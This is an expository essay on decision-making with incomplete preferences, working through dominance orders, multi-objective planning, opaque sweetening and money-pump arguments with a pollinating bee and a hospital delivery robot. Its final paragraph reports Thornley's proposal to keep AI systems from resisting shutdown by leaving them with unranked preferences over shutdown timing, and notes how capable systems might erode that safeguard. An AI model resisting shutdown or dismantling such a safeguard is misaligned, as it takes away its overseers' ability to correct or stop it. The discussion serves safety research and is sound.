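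The weak and weak* orders can rank the same two policies in opposite ways. In an example from the planning paper, restated for the bee, the first policy has probabilities of 0.3 for p1, 0.2 for p2 and 0.5 for p4, and the second has 0.5 for p2, 0.3 for p3 and 0.2 for p4. The weak order ranks the first policy higher because it has some chance of p1, while the weak* order ranks the second higher because it is less likely to end in p4. The strong order leaves them unranked, which seems right, since the owner hasn't said how much risk of failure he would accept for a chance of p1.

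### From dominance to several objectives

A planner can't list every policy and compare them in pairs. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu therefore take the product of the MDP and the preference automaton, and for each set used in the chosen order, they add the objective of maximising the probability of ending in that set. The result is a multi-objective MDP, which is an MDP with a list of scores in place of a single reward.

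For the hospital robot under the weak order, a trip that ends in M+ scores 0 on {L}, 1 on {M+} and 1 on {M, M+}. A trip that ends in L scores 1, 0 and 0 on the same sets. A policy's average score on each set is therefore the probability that its trip ends in that set. X scores (0.5, 0.3, 0.3) and Z scores (0.3, 0.6, 0.6).

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Rahmani and colleagues proved that a Pareto-optimal policy is undominated in the weak order, and the longer paper extends the theorem to the other two orders. The proof is short because the list of scores contains exactly the probabilities that determine dominance. The theorem lets planners use existing software for multi-objective problems.

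Finding every Pareto-optimal policy is generally infeasible, so the researchers computed a sample. They put a weight on each objective, added up the weighted scores, and solved the result as an MDP with one reward. If all the weights are positive, the best policy must be Pareto-optimal, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher total. If some weights are zero, the best policy may not be Pareto-optimal. For example, if all the weight is on {M, M+}, then M and M+ get the same score, and the planner may choose a policy that leaves the post behind.

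### Results in the garden

The bee has enough charge for 12 steps. It must hide whenever a bird enters its cell, and it can't pollinate in the rain, which becomes more likely with each dry step. The researchers drew 1,000 sets of random weights for each order and solved for a policy each time. No policy in a sample dominated another. Positive weights guarantee this mathematically, so the result is more a check on the program than evidence for the method.

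The weights define a utility function, although the papers do not give this interpretation. Suppose the weights on {p1}, {p1, p2} and {p1, p3} are 0.434, 0.339 and 0.227. A trip that ends in p1 gets a total of 1, because p1 is in all three sets. A trip that ends in p2 gets 0.339, one that ends in p3 gets 0.227, and one that ends in p4 gets 0. Choosing the weights therefore means deciding how strongly the owner prefers each outcome. Four of the reported policies show how much this choice matters.

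| Worth of p2 (p1 is worth 1) | Worth of p3 | Chance of p1 | Chance of p2 | Chance of p3 | Chance of p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.541 | 0.318 | 0.068 | 0.806 | 0.119 | 0.007 |
| 0.438 | 0.199 | 0.146 | 0.580 | 0.249 | 0.025 |
| 0.208 | 0.050 | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.547 | 0.021 |
| 0.223 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.011 | 0.741 | 0.009 |

The chance of p1 never gets much above 0.24, however little the other outcomes are worth. Achieving p1 takes at least 12 steps, which uses all the bee's charge, so one interruption from the bird or the rain at the wrong moment is enough to prevent it. A failed attempt often still achieves p3, because the bee has pollinated the tulips by then. This is why p3 has the highest chance in the third row even though it is worth only 0.05 there.

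In a harder version of the garden, each move takes the bee to the intended cell only 70% of the time. With equal weights, the planner now mostly aims for p2 instead of the tulips.

| Order used, with equal weights | Worth of p2 and of p3 | Chance of p1 | Chance of p2 | Chance of p3 | Chance of p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three, reliable moves | 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 | 0.241 | 0.053 | 0.699 | 0.007 |
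| Weak, unreliable moves | 1/3 | 0.008 | 0.821 | 0.120 | 0.051 |
| Strong, unreliable moves | 1/2 | 0.002 | 0.931 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weak*, unreliable moves | 2/3 | 0.000 | 0.953 | 0.007 | 0.040 |

The researchers attribute the switch to the lower chance of reaching the tulips and then another flower. The smaller differences between the last three rows arise because, with equal weights, the values of p2 and p3 depend on the order. The bee has less reason to gamble on p1 when p2 and p3 are worth more compared with p1.

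The same calculation explains why the weak and weak* orders disagree. With p4 worth 0, any choice of weights under the weak order makes p1 worth at least as much as p2 and p3 put together. Under the weak* order, p1 is worth at most that much. Each order therefore assumes something about how strongly the owner prefers p1, and the two assumptions are opposite. The owner said nothing to support either, and without such information there is reason to use the strong order. The strong order usually needs more objectives. For the bee it needs four, because it also checks {p1, p2, p3}, but in a large model the number can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

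### Sets of utility functions

If a user can say something about the strength of her preferences but cannot settle on one utility function, the planner can use a set of utility functions. One policy is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set, and it is strictly better if it is also higher under at least one.

The hospital's two functions can again represent two things the user cares about. The laboratory's function assigns 10 to L, 6 to M, 7 to M+ and 0 to N. The ward's function assigns them 4, 8, 9 and 0, respectively.

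| Policy | Laboratory's function | Ward's function |
|---|---|---|
| X | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Y | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Z | 7.2 | 6.6 |

Z is now better than X, although dominance did not rank them. Both policies deliver L with probability at least 0.3, M+ with at least 0.3 and N with at least 0.1. In the remaining 0.3, Z always delivers M+, while X delivers L two-thirds of the time and nothing otherwise. The user can't rank M+ against L, but she may easily prefer a certain M+ to a two-thirds chance of L. The certain M+ is worth 7 on the laboratory's function and the chance of L is worth 6.67. On the ward's function, the values are 9 and 2.67.

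The result depends on the numbers. If L were worth 11 on the laboratory's function, X would score 7.6 and Z 7.5, and the pair would be unranked again. Strong dominance can rank so few policies because it is the limiting case in which the set contains every utility function that respects the user's ranking, including functions on which L is worth a thousand times as much as M+.

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok worked out in 2004 which preferences a set of utility functions can represent. For lotteries over a finite number of outcomes, their theorem says that such a set exists exactly when the preferences meet three conditions:

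- The relation "at least as good as" is a preorder.
- Independence holds: f is at least as good as g exactly when a mixture of f with any third lottery h is at least as good as the same mixture of g with h.
- Continuity holds: if f is at least as good as g for probabilities that come ever closer to some limit, it is also at least as good at the limit.

These are the usual axioms of expected utility, except for completeness. Independence allowed the user to ignore what X and Z have in common.

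Unlike minimax regret, this method does not require the functions to share a scale. Doubling every number in the ward's function changes none of the comparisons, because the method compares each function's numbers only with one another. Adding a weighted average of the two functions to the set also leaves the comparisons unchanged, because if both functions rank one policy above another, so does the average.

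### Options that are never best

An option passes the first step of Levi's rule if it has the highest expected utility under at least one permissible weighting of the utility functions. Levi calls such options E-admissible. Every maximal option is E-admissible when there is only one utility function, but when there are several, a maximal option may not be E-admissible. The earlier plan to leave everything with a porter is an example.

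Suppose the sample could also be sent to a smaller laboratory, and that this option, S, scores 8 on the laboratory's function and 5 on the ward's. Neither L nor M+ beats S on both functions, so S is maximal. If the laboratory's function has weight w, the averages are 4 + 6w for L and 9 − 2w for M+, as before, and 5 + 3w for S. S is ahead of L only if w is below one third, and ahead of M+ only if w is above 0.8. No weight satisfies both conditions, so S is never best.

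A fair coin between L and M+ scores 8.5 and 6.5, which is better than S on both functions. In general, with finitely many options and functions, an option is best under some weighting exactly when no random mixture of options scores higher on every function. The fair coin doesn't beat the plan with the porter, which scored 7.2 on both functions, but choosing L one time in five and M+ the rest of the time does, with scores of 7.6 and 8.

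If the robot may randomise, it doesn't matter that a weighted-sum planner can never return S, because a mixture is better. But some hospitals might insist on a policy without random choices, perhaps so that an inspector can reproduce each decision. S is then undominated, but no choice of weights will select it. A planner could find S by maximising one score while requiring a minimum on the other. For example, S has the highest laboratory score of any delivery that scores at least 4.5 on the ward's function.

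Maximizing a weighted sum is also a poor way to find mixtures. L and M+ tie only when w is exactly 0.625, and at any other weight the coin flip between them scores below the better of the two. Planning with a thousand random weights would almost certainly return only L and M+. The user might never learn that a compromise was available unless the planner mixed the policies it had found and showed her the results.

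Recommending the coin over S is odd in one respect, however, because after the toss the robot will deliver either L or M+, and neither is better than S. Philosophers have argued at length about cases like this, mostly starting from an example with two closed boxes.

### Opaque sweetening

In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) considers someone who has no preference between two items and would still have none if either were slightly improved. The robot's user is in this position if, as before, the sample can come with its paperwork (L+) and she does not rank either sample delivery against either medicine delivery.

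Suppose a porter tossed a fair coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets the sample and which gets the medicine. He then sweetened the red box by adding the paperwork or the post, whichever belongs with its contents. The robot can carry only one box and can't look inside.

| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Red, sweetened | L+ | M+ |
| Blue | M | L |

The argument for taking the red box is that each box is equally likely to contain the sample or the medicine, but only the red one is sure to contain the paperwork or the post as well. Strong dominance therefore ranks the red box above the blue one, as does every utility function consistent with the user's ranking.

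We can spell this out by imagining a green box that contains L if the coin landed heads and M if it landed tails. The red box is better than the green one however the coin landed. The green and blue boxes each offer an even chance of L or M, and differ only in which side of the coin leads to which delivery. If that doesn't matter to anyone, the green and blue boxes are equally good, so the red box is better than the blue one.

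One can argue for indifference by considering each result of the coin toss separately. If the coin landed heads, the choice is between L+ and M. If it landed tails, the choice is between M+ and L. The user can't rank either pair, so the robot already knows that it would have no preference for the red box if it saw the coin. Insisting on red now seems strange when an adviser with the same preferences and more information would see no reason to.

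Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, call the principle behind this argument Statewise Negative Dominance. Under this principle, one gamble is better than another only if it gives a better result in at least one state of the world. They list Miriam Schoenfield, Adam Bales and colleagues, and Ryan Doody among those who accept it, and Hare, Ralf Bader and Wlodek Rabinowicz among those who reject it. Anyone who accepts it has to give up part of the argument from the green box, most likely the claim that green and blue are equally good. They would then have to say that it matters whether the medicine goes with heads or with tails, which is hard to believe when the coin has no other effect on the patients.

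Given what she knows, the adviser would see no reason to insist on the red box, but she wouldn't object to it either. Both sides agree that the robot may take the red box and disagree only about whether it may take the blue one, so a designer can have the robot take the red box without settling the argument.

### Negative Dominance

Negative Dominance is a weaker principle that keeps some of the appeal of the statewise one and avoids its conflict with stochastic dominance. In Lederman's formulation, someone may strictly prefer one lottery to another only if she strictly prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The two outcomes need not belong to the same state. A preference for the red box meets this condition because L+ is better than L, even though no single toss puts L+ in the red box and L in the blue one.

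Neither L nor M+ is better than S, so by Negative Dominance a coin flip between them is not better than S either, even though it scores higher on both functions. Lederman defends the principle on the grounds that a person only ever receives one of a lottery's outcomes, never the lottery itself. Tarsney and colleagues add that if no possible result of one lottery is preferable to any possible result of another, it is hard to see what could require a person to choose the first. The principle is uncontroversial for complete preferences.

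Lederman shows that Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence, given some assumptions that look modest. His example is a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. Write (4, −2) for gaining four apples and losing two oranges. She ranks neither (4, −2) nor (−2, 4) against keeping what she has, (0, 0). Assume that when a gamble affects only one kind of fruit, she values it at its average. The argument then has five steps:

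1. An even chance of gaining or losing four apples is as good as (0, 0), and so is the same gamble with oranges.
2. By Independence, so is a mixture of the two gambles, which gives (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) a probability of one quarter each.
3. Improve (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). By Independence, the mixture is now better than (0, 0).
4. Regroup the results. An even chance of (0, 4) or (−4, 4) differs only in apples, so it is as good as (−2, 4). An even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4) differs only in oranges, so it is as good as (4, −2).
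5. By Independence again, an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2) is better than (0, 0).

But she prefers neither result to (0, 0), so the last step violates Negative Dominance.

Lederman shows that the argument needs only a weak assumption about gambles on one fruit, namely that each is as good as some definite amount of that fruit, between the worst and best results. She doesn't have to value these gambles at their average, which matters because many people dislike risk or care less about the tenth apple than the first. She can also accept some exchanges of apples for oranges, as long as there is a suitable pair of exchanges, one in each direction, that she can't rank against what she has.

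A planner that uses a set of utility functions always satisfies Independence, so it usually has to give up Negative Dominance. The exception is a set containing every function that respects the ranking of outcomes, which is equivalent to comparing policies by strong dominance alone. This satisfies both principles, but it leaves X and Z unranked, along with many other pairs that the user could compare. In Lederman's example, it would not even rank an equal chance of ten apples or none against a single apple.

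### Which principle to give up

Because of this conflict, Lederman explores theories without full Independence. In his proposed theory, a lottery is as good as its average if all its outcomes are ranked against one another, as in a lottery between ten apples and none. The theory also includes the repaired form of stochastic dominance, and he proves that the theory is consistent with Negative Dominance. He has not found a simple formula for utilities that would represent such preferences.

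That is a serious drawback for a planner, because independence justifies the standard algorithms in summarising everything after a state by an average score or a list of average scores. Without independence, whether one continuation is better than another can depend on what would have happened in branches the robot didn't enter, so the planner may have to compare whole policies.

Tarsney and colleagues instead use Negative Dominance in an argument that outcomes are never incomparable. Suppose two patients would each benefit from a test or from pain relief, and the two benefits are incomparable for each patient. Under the first plan, a coin decides which patient gets the test and which gets the relief. Under the second, the coin decides whether both get a slightly faster test or both get the relief. Each patient has an even chance of the relief under either plan, and the second plan improves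 the test, so it is better for both. But if the test and relief are incomparable, neither two faster tests nor two reliefs are better than one test and one relief. Negative Dominance then implies that the second plan isn't better, although it gives each patient a better prospect.

Someone who believes in incomparable outcomes has to reject either Negative Dominance or the principle that a plan is better if it improves everyone's prospects. Tarsney and colleagues think rejecting Negative Dominance is the most natural choice, especially for those who, like Broome, attribute incomparability to the vagueness of "better". If the coin is better than S on every way of making "better" precise, then it is definitely better than S, even though neither L nor M+ is definitely better than S.

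If the two functions are guesses about a user who has a definite preference, the case for the coin over S is very strong. She would prefer the coin by 8.5 to 8 if the laboratory's function were hers, and by 6.5 to 5 if the ward's were. The robot doesn't need to know which function is right, although asking her would be better still. Lederman's intuition has less force in this case, because one of the coin's two results is better than S by the user's own preferences, even though the robot can't tell which.

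If both functions describe things the user cares about and no ranking exists, it is less clear that the coin is better. But Negative Dominance gives no reason to prefer S either, since S is not better than L or M+. The robot may therefore toss the coin whichever principle is correct. It goes beyond what both principles support only if it tells her that S would have been a mistake, or removes S from the list before she sees it.

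## Sequences of choices and the risk of ending worse off

A rule that is safe for a single choice can go wrong when the hospital robot applies it twice. Suppose the robot has loaded the medicine and the post (M+), and a porter offers to swap them for the sample (L). The user has not ranked L against M+, so the robot may switch. A second porter then offers to swap the sample for the medicine without the post (M). The user has not ranked M against L either, so the robot may switch again. If it switches both times, it delivers M, which is worse than the M+ it started with, even though it learned nothing new along the way.

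Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump. The best-known version involves cyclic preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays ten cents for each exchange. Every third exchange returns the stamp she started with, so a dealer can keep taking her money. The robot's preferences contain no cycle, and it loses the post rather than money.

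Under any complete ranking, the robot would not have made both switches. If L is at least as good as M+, it is better than M, which rules out the second switch. If L is worse than M+, the first switch is ruled out. Each of the five completions of the user's preferences therefore rules out at least one switch, while her actual preferences rule out neither. This is why some philosophers use the money pump to argue that rational preferences must be complete.

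### Permitted to lose and bound to lose

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) distinguishes pumps that force a loss from pumps that merely allow one. In a forcing pump, the agent's preferences require it to go along at every step. The robot's pump is non-forcing, because the robot could have kept M+ at the first door or L at the second. Nobody could rely on this pump to make money, since the robot might stop at L, which would be an even exchange.

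A designer should still worry about this risk. If the robot tosses a fair coin at each door, it ends with M+ half the time, L a quarter of the time and M a quarter of the time. When it ends with M, it has left the post behind and gained nothing in return.

A fixed tie-breaker can make the loss certain. Suppose the robot picks the faster delivery whenever two are unranked, and M is again the quickest of the three deliveries and M+ the slowest. The robot will then accept both exchanges every time, even though the user's preferences do not require it to.

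Foresight solves this version of the problem. The robot can use backward induction, which means working out its last choice first and using the result to make earlier choices. It predicts that it would take M at the second door, so accepting the first porter's offer would in effect mean trading M+ for M, and the robot refuses.

Predicting its later choice helps the robot less when that choice is random. If the robot would toss a coin at the second door, accepting the first exchange gives it an even chance of L or M. This gamble averages 8 on the laboratory's utility function and 6 on the ward's, compared with 7 and 9 for M+. Neither the gamble nor M+ ranks above the other, so the robot may still accept, and half the time it will then lose the post.

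### Rules that prevent the loss

One remedy is to choose a whole plan and keep to it. The robot has three plans here: keep M+, switch once and deliver L, or switch twice and deliver M. M is worse than M+, so the robot picks one of the first two plans. Making a plan isn't enough if the robot reconsiders it at every step. It could set out intending to deliver L, find at the second door that neither L nor M is better than the other, and take M.

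Edward McClennen introduced the idea of a "resolute" chooser, who carries out her original plan even if a later step goes against her preferences at the time. No step in the robot's plan goes against its preferences, since keeping L is as permissible as taking M. But the robot needs to know the possible offers in advance and remember its plan.

As another remedy, Elliott Thornley proposed that an agent should never settle on an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up M+ for L, the robot would refuse M. In a reply to Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he included this policy in a broader rule. Under this rule, an agent should avoid any sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to something at least as good on all of its utility functions and better on at least one. It may choose arbitrarily among the rest.

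Thornley named this the Caprice Rule, after Brian Weatherson's rule for people who have several probability functions instead of one. In *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*, Weatherson argued that existing proposals for such cases were incoherent, and offered a more modest alternative.

The robot doesn't have to remember everything it has turned down. If it has refused both M and M+, it can forget M, because anything worse than M is also worse than M+. With complete preferences, it never needs to remember more than one option. If some pairs are unranked, the list can be as long as the largest set of options in which no two are ranked against each other.

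The simplest remedy is to switch only for a strict improvement, a rule the economist Truman Bewley calls inertia. A robot that follows it never gives up M+ for L, and it only has to know what it is carrying. Inertia also has some appeal as an account of human behaviour. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, notes that behavioural economists usually explain people's attachment to what they have by assuming that their preferences change with their possessions, which makes it impossible to judge whether a decision made someone better off. If preferences are incomplete, people can keep what they have without any change in what they want. Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, treats keeping the status quo as a reasonable heuristic for options whose values are incommensurate.

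Inertia fails when the route to a better option passes through one that is unranked against the current option. Suppose the robot starts with M, can exchange it for L, and can then exchange L for M+. It refuses the first exchange because L is not better than M, so it never gets M+. Thornley raises this objection in *Why Not Subagents?* using an example with the same structure.

| Rule | Possible results of M+, then L, then M | Possible results of M, then L, then M+ | What the robot needs |
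|---|---|---|---|
| Take any unbeaten option at each step | M+, L or M | M, L or M+ | nothing extra |
| Choose a whole plan and keep to it | M+ or L | L or M+ | the possible offers and the plan |
| Never settle for less than a refused option | M+ or L | M, L or M+ | a list of refused options |
| Switch only for a strict improvement | M+ | M | its present load |

A rule that considers only refused options doesn't help in the second sequence, because the robot has not yet refused M+ when it turns down L. Thornley's broader rule helps because it also covers options the robot could reach later.

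Inertia also gives a lot of power to whoever sets the starting point. If a night porter always loads the sample first, the robot will go to the laboratory every time, whatever the ward offers.

### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Gustafsson agrees that the robot can escape the first pump, but thinks it must do so by refusing the first exchange. His argument runs as follows:

1. It would be irrational to make both exchanges, because the robot would knowingly give up the post for nothing.
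2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it is irrational, unless the fault lies in the chooser's beliefs or preferences.
3. The second exchange is not irrational, because M+ is no longer available and M is not worse than L.
4. The first exchange is therefore irrational. Whether it is irrational cannot depend on what the robot later happens to do, so the robot should refuse it even if it would go on to deliver L.

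This supports a rule of precaution against giving up an option for a later choice that might leave you with something worse and cannot leave you with anything better. The rule blocks the first money pump, but Gustafsson builds a second that exploits agents who follow it.

In the hospital example, suppose the robot has loaded the medicine, the post and a clean blanket. The user prefers this load to M+, and prefers the sample with its paperwork (L+) to L. However, the user does not rank sample deliveries against ward deliveries. A porter makes the robot up to four offers and stops as soon as it accepts one.

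| Offer | If the robot accepts | If the robot refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M+ | it hears offer 2 |
| 2 | M | it hears offer 3 |
| 3 | L+ | it hears offer 4 |
| 4 | L | it keeps the medicine, post and blanket |

At the fourth offer, the robot could take L or keep its full load, because neither is better. Refusing the third offer might therefore leave it with L, which is worse than L+, and could not lead to anything better than L+. Precaution requires it to accept L+. The robot foresees this at the second offer, so it is in effect choosing between M and L+, and either is permissible. Refusing the first offer might therefore leave it with M, which is worse than M+, and could not lead to anything better than M+. So the robot has to accept the first offer. It leaves the blanket behind, although it could have kept everything by refusing all four offers.

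This pump is forcing, given the rule of precaution, and Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires complete preferences. He also assumes that if preferences force an irrational choice in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, however unlikely the pump is.

### Does a refused option still matter?

The argument depends most on its third step, where Gustafsson assumes that only the options still available bear on whether a choice is rational, and so treats M+ as a sunk cost once the robot has given it up. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, raises the question of whether such arguments wrongly assume that agents have no memory. Gustafsson explained in a separate online reply that even a robot that remembers M+ perfectly has no reason to reject M because of it at the second door, since M+ is not one of the options there.

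*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives a formal version of the opposing view. Its rule has an agent find the plans that are acceptable now, then drop any that was previously worse than another of them. The rule uses the past only to choose among acceptable options, so it never makes the agent act against its preferences. This seems a good answer to the objection that the agent is honouring sunk costs. People usually warn against doing so because it leads someone to persist with a worse option, but the robot loses nothing by keeping L instead of taking M.

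A robot that remembers what it has refused also avoids the forced loss in the four offers. It would refuse L at the fourth offer after turning down L+, and refuse M at the second offer after turning down M+. It can therefore refuse the first offer safely, and ends with either L+ or its full load. The loss was forced because the robot could not rely on its own later choices.

Gustafsson may still be right that taking M at the second door would not be irrational in itself. A designer doesn't need to settle that, because the program can exclude M whether or not rationality requires it. The designer also has reason to care how likely a money pump is, which Gustafsson deliberately ignores in his argument. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley stresses that money-pump arguments rest on substantive assumptions, so their conclusions are not theorems. He thinks a crucial assumption is probably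 false.

Many people have incomplete preferences, and *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences* (2013) argues that decision theory should be revised to offer them some advice. Gustafsson is not persuaded by how common such preferences are, since many people may be irrational.

Gustafsson's argument applies to pairs that would remain unranked after the comparison, and has little bearing on gaps that result from a lack of time. This is because he takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, much as a calculator can work out any sum without storing them all. By this standard, a robot that would rank L against M after another minute of computing already has a preference between them.

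*Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (Mandler 2005) argues that someone with incomplete preferences can rationally make intransitive choices. To an observer, the robot's two switches form the same cycle as its earlier choices by speed. With inertia, its choices can still fail to form a ranking. It keeps L when offered M+ and keeps M when offered L, although it would exchange M for M+, but it never ends up with less than it started with.

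Violations of transitivity in the preferences themselves are more troubling. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Ryan Doody argues that such violations follow if an agent with incomplete preferences accepts that it should never disprefer an option that never does worse. Under that principle, the robot in the earlier closed-box example should not prefer the sweetened red box to the blue one. But red is better than the green box, and green seems as good as blue. If the porter improves green very slightly, it should be better than blue and still worse than red. The robot may then exchange red for blue, and has a positive reason to exchange blue for the improved green box. Doody considers this kind of money pump more serious than the one for completeness. A designer can avoid it by having the robot keep the red box.

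### Replanning and forgetting

These remedies require information about the past, which planners often discard. Many planners recompute their plans from the present state whenever something changes. At the second door, the state may record only that the robot carries L and can exchange it for M, whether the robot has just given up M+ or there was never any post. A policy that depends on the state alone can't refuse M in the first case and allow it in the second. Kulkarni and Fu's safety check compares only neighbouring states, so it misses losses for the same reason.

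The designer can add the refused options to the state, but this makes the model larger. Recording which of ten options the robot has refused could multiply the number of states by up to 1,024. A robot with little memory may be unable to store the larger model.

A simpler method is to choose one completion before each trip and follow it until the trip ends. For example, the robot could store a single weight for combining the two utility functions. If the laboratory's function has a weight of 0.7, L scores 8.2, M+ 7.6 and M 6.6, so the robot switches to L and then keeps it. At equal weights, M+ scores highest, so the robot never switches. It can replan any number of times without losing the post, provided that it keeps the same weight. The robot should delete the weight when the trip ends and should not record it as one of the user's preferences.

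The robot could also physically commit to its decision by leaving the medicine with the porter and taking a route that doesn't pass the ward. It then wouldn't need to remember anything, but it couldn't change its plan if the laboratory turned out to be closed.

A rule against choosing anything worse than a refused option needs an exception for cases where options unexpectedly disappear. Suppose the robot gives up M+ for L and then learns that the laboratory has closed, so that it can deliver only M or nothing (N). Both are worse than M+, so the rule, read literally, would forbid both. The robot should first discard N, because M is better, and apply the rule only if more than one unbeaten option remains.

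### When a reversal is learning

Whether the robot should avoid a reversal depends on what happened between the two choices. Suppose the user prefers either the sample or the medicine, but the robot doesn't know which and considers the two candidate utility functions used earlier equally likely. The robot exchanges M+ for L, and then the user calls to say that the ward matters most. The robot now knows that M is worth 8 and L is worth 4, so it should take M, even though it gave up M+ earlier.

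A robot that refused M because it had once had M+ would throw away 4 for the sake of looking consistent. If it expects the call, the first exchange can even be sensible. Afterwards, it can keep L if she prefers the sample, which is worth 10, or take M if she prefers the medicine, which is worth 8. The average is 9, compared with 8 for keeping M+ without asking. Half the time the robot will end with M and may regret the exchange, but it was the better plan when it had to choose. (Waiting for her call before giving anything up would be better still.)

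Gustafsson's rule of precaution doesn't apply here, because he assumes in his pumps that preferences stay fixed. The same is true of the short form of Thornley's rule. To apply either rule to a robot that is still learning, the designer should compare plans that specify what to do after each possible answer. The plan "take L, then take M whatever happens" gives up the post for nothing, but "take L, then take M if she prefers the medicine" does not.

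Finishing a computation can justify a reversal in the same way. If the robot sets out for the laboratory because it has not finished evaluating L, and then finds that L is worth less than M, it should turn back if it has enough charge.

If the outcomes are incomparable, nothing of this kind happens between the two doors, because the user has finished comparing and neither porter brings news about the patients. The second exchange only completes the loss of the post. *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* points out that some models explain a preference for keeping options open by assuming that incompleteness is temporary. Where it is permanent, that reason for keeping options open no longer applies, although a patient may still want the right to choose.

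The criticism the two exchanges deserve also depends on the source of the gap. If the user has a ranking that the robot doesn't know, at least one exchange went against it, because every completion rules out one of them. The robot definitely made a mistake but couldn't tell which exchange it was. If "better" is merely vague, at least one exchange was a mistake on each way of making the word precise. If the outcomes are incomparable, neither exchange was a mistake in itself, and only the combination is open to criticism. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), also by Gustafsson, examines this distinction between incomplete and indeterminate preferences.

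The robot can record what prompted each reversal. If the log contains an answer from the user, a finished calculation or a change in the building, the reversal may have been reasonable. If it contains only another offer, the designer should check for a money pump, a series of trades that each seem acceptable but together leave the robot worse off.

### Pressure to complete preferences

The robot should normally discard its record of refused options when a trip ends. Suppose it turns down M+ for L on Monday, and on Tuesday there is no post, so it can deliver only L or M. If Monday's refusal of M+ still ruled out M, the robot would have to go to the laboratory again on Tuesday and on every later day without post.

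But starting afresh each day can also produce a worse total than the robot could have achieved. If it delivers L on Monday and M on Tuesday, the hospital gets one sample and one box of medicine. Delivering M+ on Monday and L on Tuesday would have provided the same two things and the post as well, which is better if only the totals matter.

Wentworth and Lorell build a general argument on this kind of loss, treating incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. In their example, two people who disagree about anchovies have to share a pizza. For the robot, the members would be the laboratory's utility function and the ward's. The ward's function vetoes exchanging M for L, and the laboratory's vetoes exchanging L for M+, although both rank M+ above M. Both members would gain by agreeing to waive some of these vetoes.

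Suppose the robot makes 100 trips, starting with M on 60 and L on 40. On each trip, it receives one offer, either to swap M for L or to swap L for M+. Under the agreement, the laboratory's side always waives its veto. A random draw before the first trip decides whether the ward's side also waives its veto, with a two-thirds probability that it does.

| Arrangement | Average trips ending in L | In M | In M+ | Laboratory's average | Ward's average |
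|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 40 | 60 | 0 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| They make the agreement | 40 | 20 | 40 | 8.0 | 6.8 |

The expected number of samples stays the same, while 40 ward deliveries gain the post. The probability of two thirds balances the exchanges into and out of L. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with such gaps has an incentive to commit itself to more complete preferences, and that only a system that maximises a single utility function has nothing left to gain.

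Thornley replies that the loss comes from the veto, which is a form of inertia, and not from the gaps in the planner's preferences. A planner that compares whole policies would reject never exchanging anything, because that policy is worse on both functions, and it could do so without completing its preferences. Wentworth answers that such a planner has to know which trades are coming, and that real agents rarely do.

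Assigning probabilities to future offers answers part of this objection. Suppose the robot holds M and thinks there is an even chance that M+ will be on offer if it first takes L. If it would accept M+ with probability *p*, then taking L gives it a 0.5*p* chance of M+ and otherwise leaves it with L, and it can compare that lottery with M. Thornley adds that missing a trade gives an agent no reason to change its preferences if it was unaware of the trade, because it never finds out what it lost.

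He grants that a farsighted designer, or a training process, might gain by completing a shortsighted agent's preferences, but whether this helps depends on which offers are likely. Suppose that on half of a shortsighted robot's trips, heading for the laboratory leads to a later chance of an improved ward delivery, and on the other half, heading for the ward leads to a later chance of an improved sample delivery. If the robot can't tell these trips apart, it misses an improvement half the time, whether it always picks the laboratory, always picks the ward or tosses a coin.

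Wentworth and Lorell's argument seems strongest for a long run of similar choices with unpredictable offers, where one fixed weight is a simple way to avoid waste. But many different weights would avoid waste, and the argument doesn't show which is right for the user. The argument also relies on averages. If each trip concerns different patients, someone whose medicine is given lower priority than another person's sample doesn't benefit from the post delivered to the ward next week. A commenter on their essay raised the related problem that an agreement to trade back later is worthless if the choice can't be reversed.

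The remedies for money pumps might complete an agent's preferences. After giving up M+ for L, a robot that remembers M+ treats L as better than M. Petersen argues that this is harmless when the agent knows its possible choices in advance. Every plan acceptable at the start remains acceptable until the agent picks one, and afterwards the agent is only carrying it out. If options appear that the agent had never considered, its behaviour may become more complete, but Petersen proves a limit that depends on the number of mutually incomparable options. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that Petersen's account merely moves all the completion to the first step. For the hospital robot, this objection is much weaker if the robot can choose a new plan for each trip.

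The dispute matters to Thornley because he wants designers to create unranked pairs deliberately. An AI system that pursues a goal may resist being shut down, since it can usually achieve more while running. Under his proposal, the system would have no preference between outcomes in which it shuts down at different times. A tie would not be enough, because the smallest benefit from delaying shutdown would break it, whereas an unranked pair can remain unranked after a small improvement to either side. If capable systems tend to complete their preferences, this safeguard will not last. Petersen's theorems show that a system can keep such gaps in its preferences without accepting foreseeable losses, but they assume the system already follows the rule and do not test one that has learned it. In his 2023 exchange with Wentworth and Lorell, Thornley wrote that the standard training method might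 be an obstacle. He also had no solution yet to the problem that such a system would be indifferent to completing its own preferences and so would have no reason to protect the gaps.
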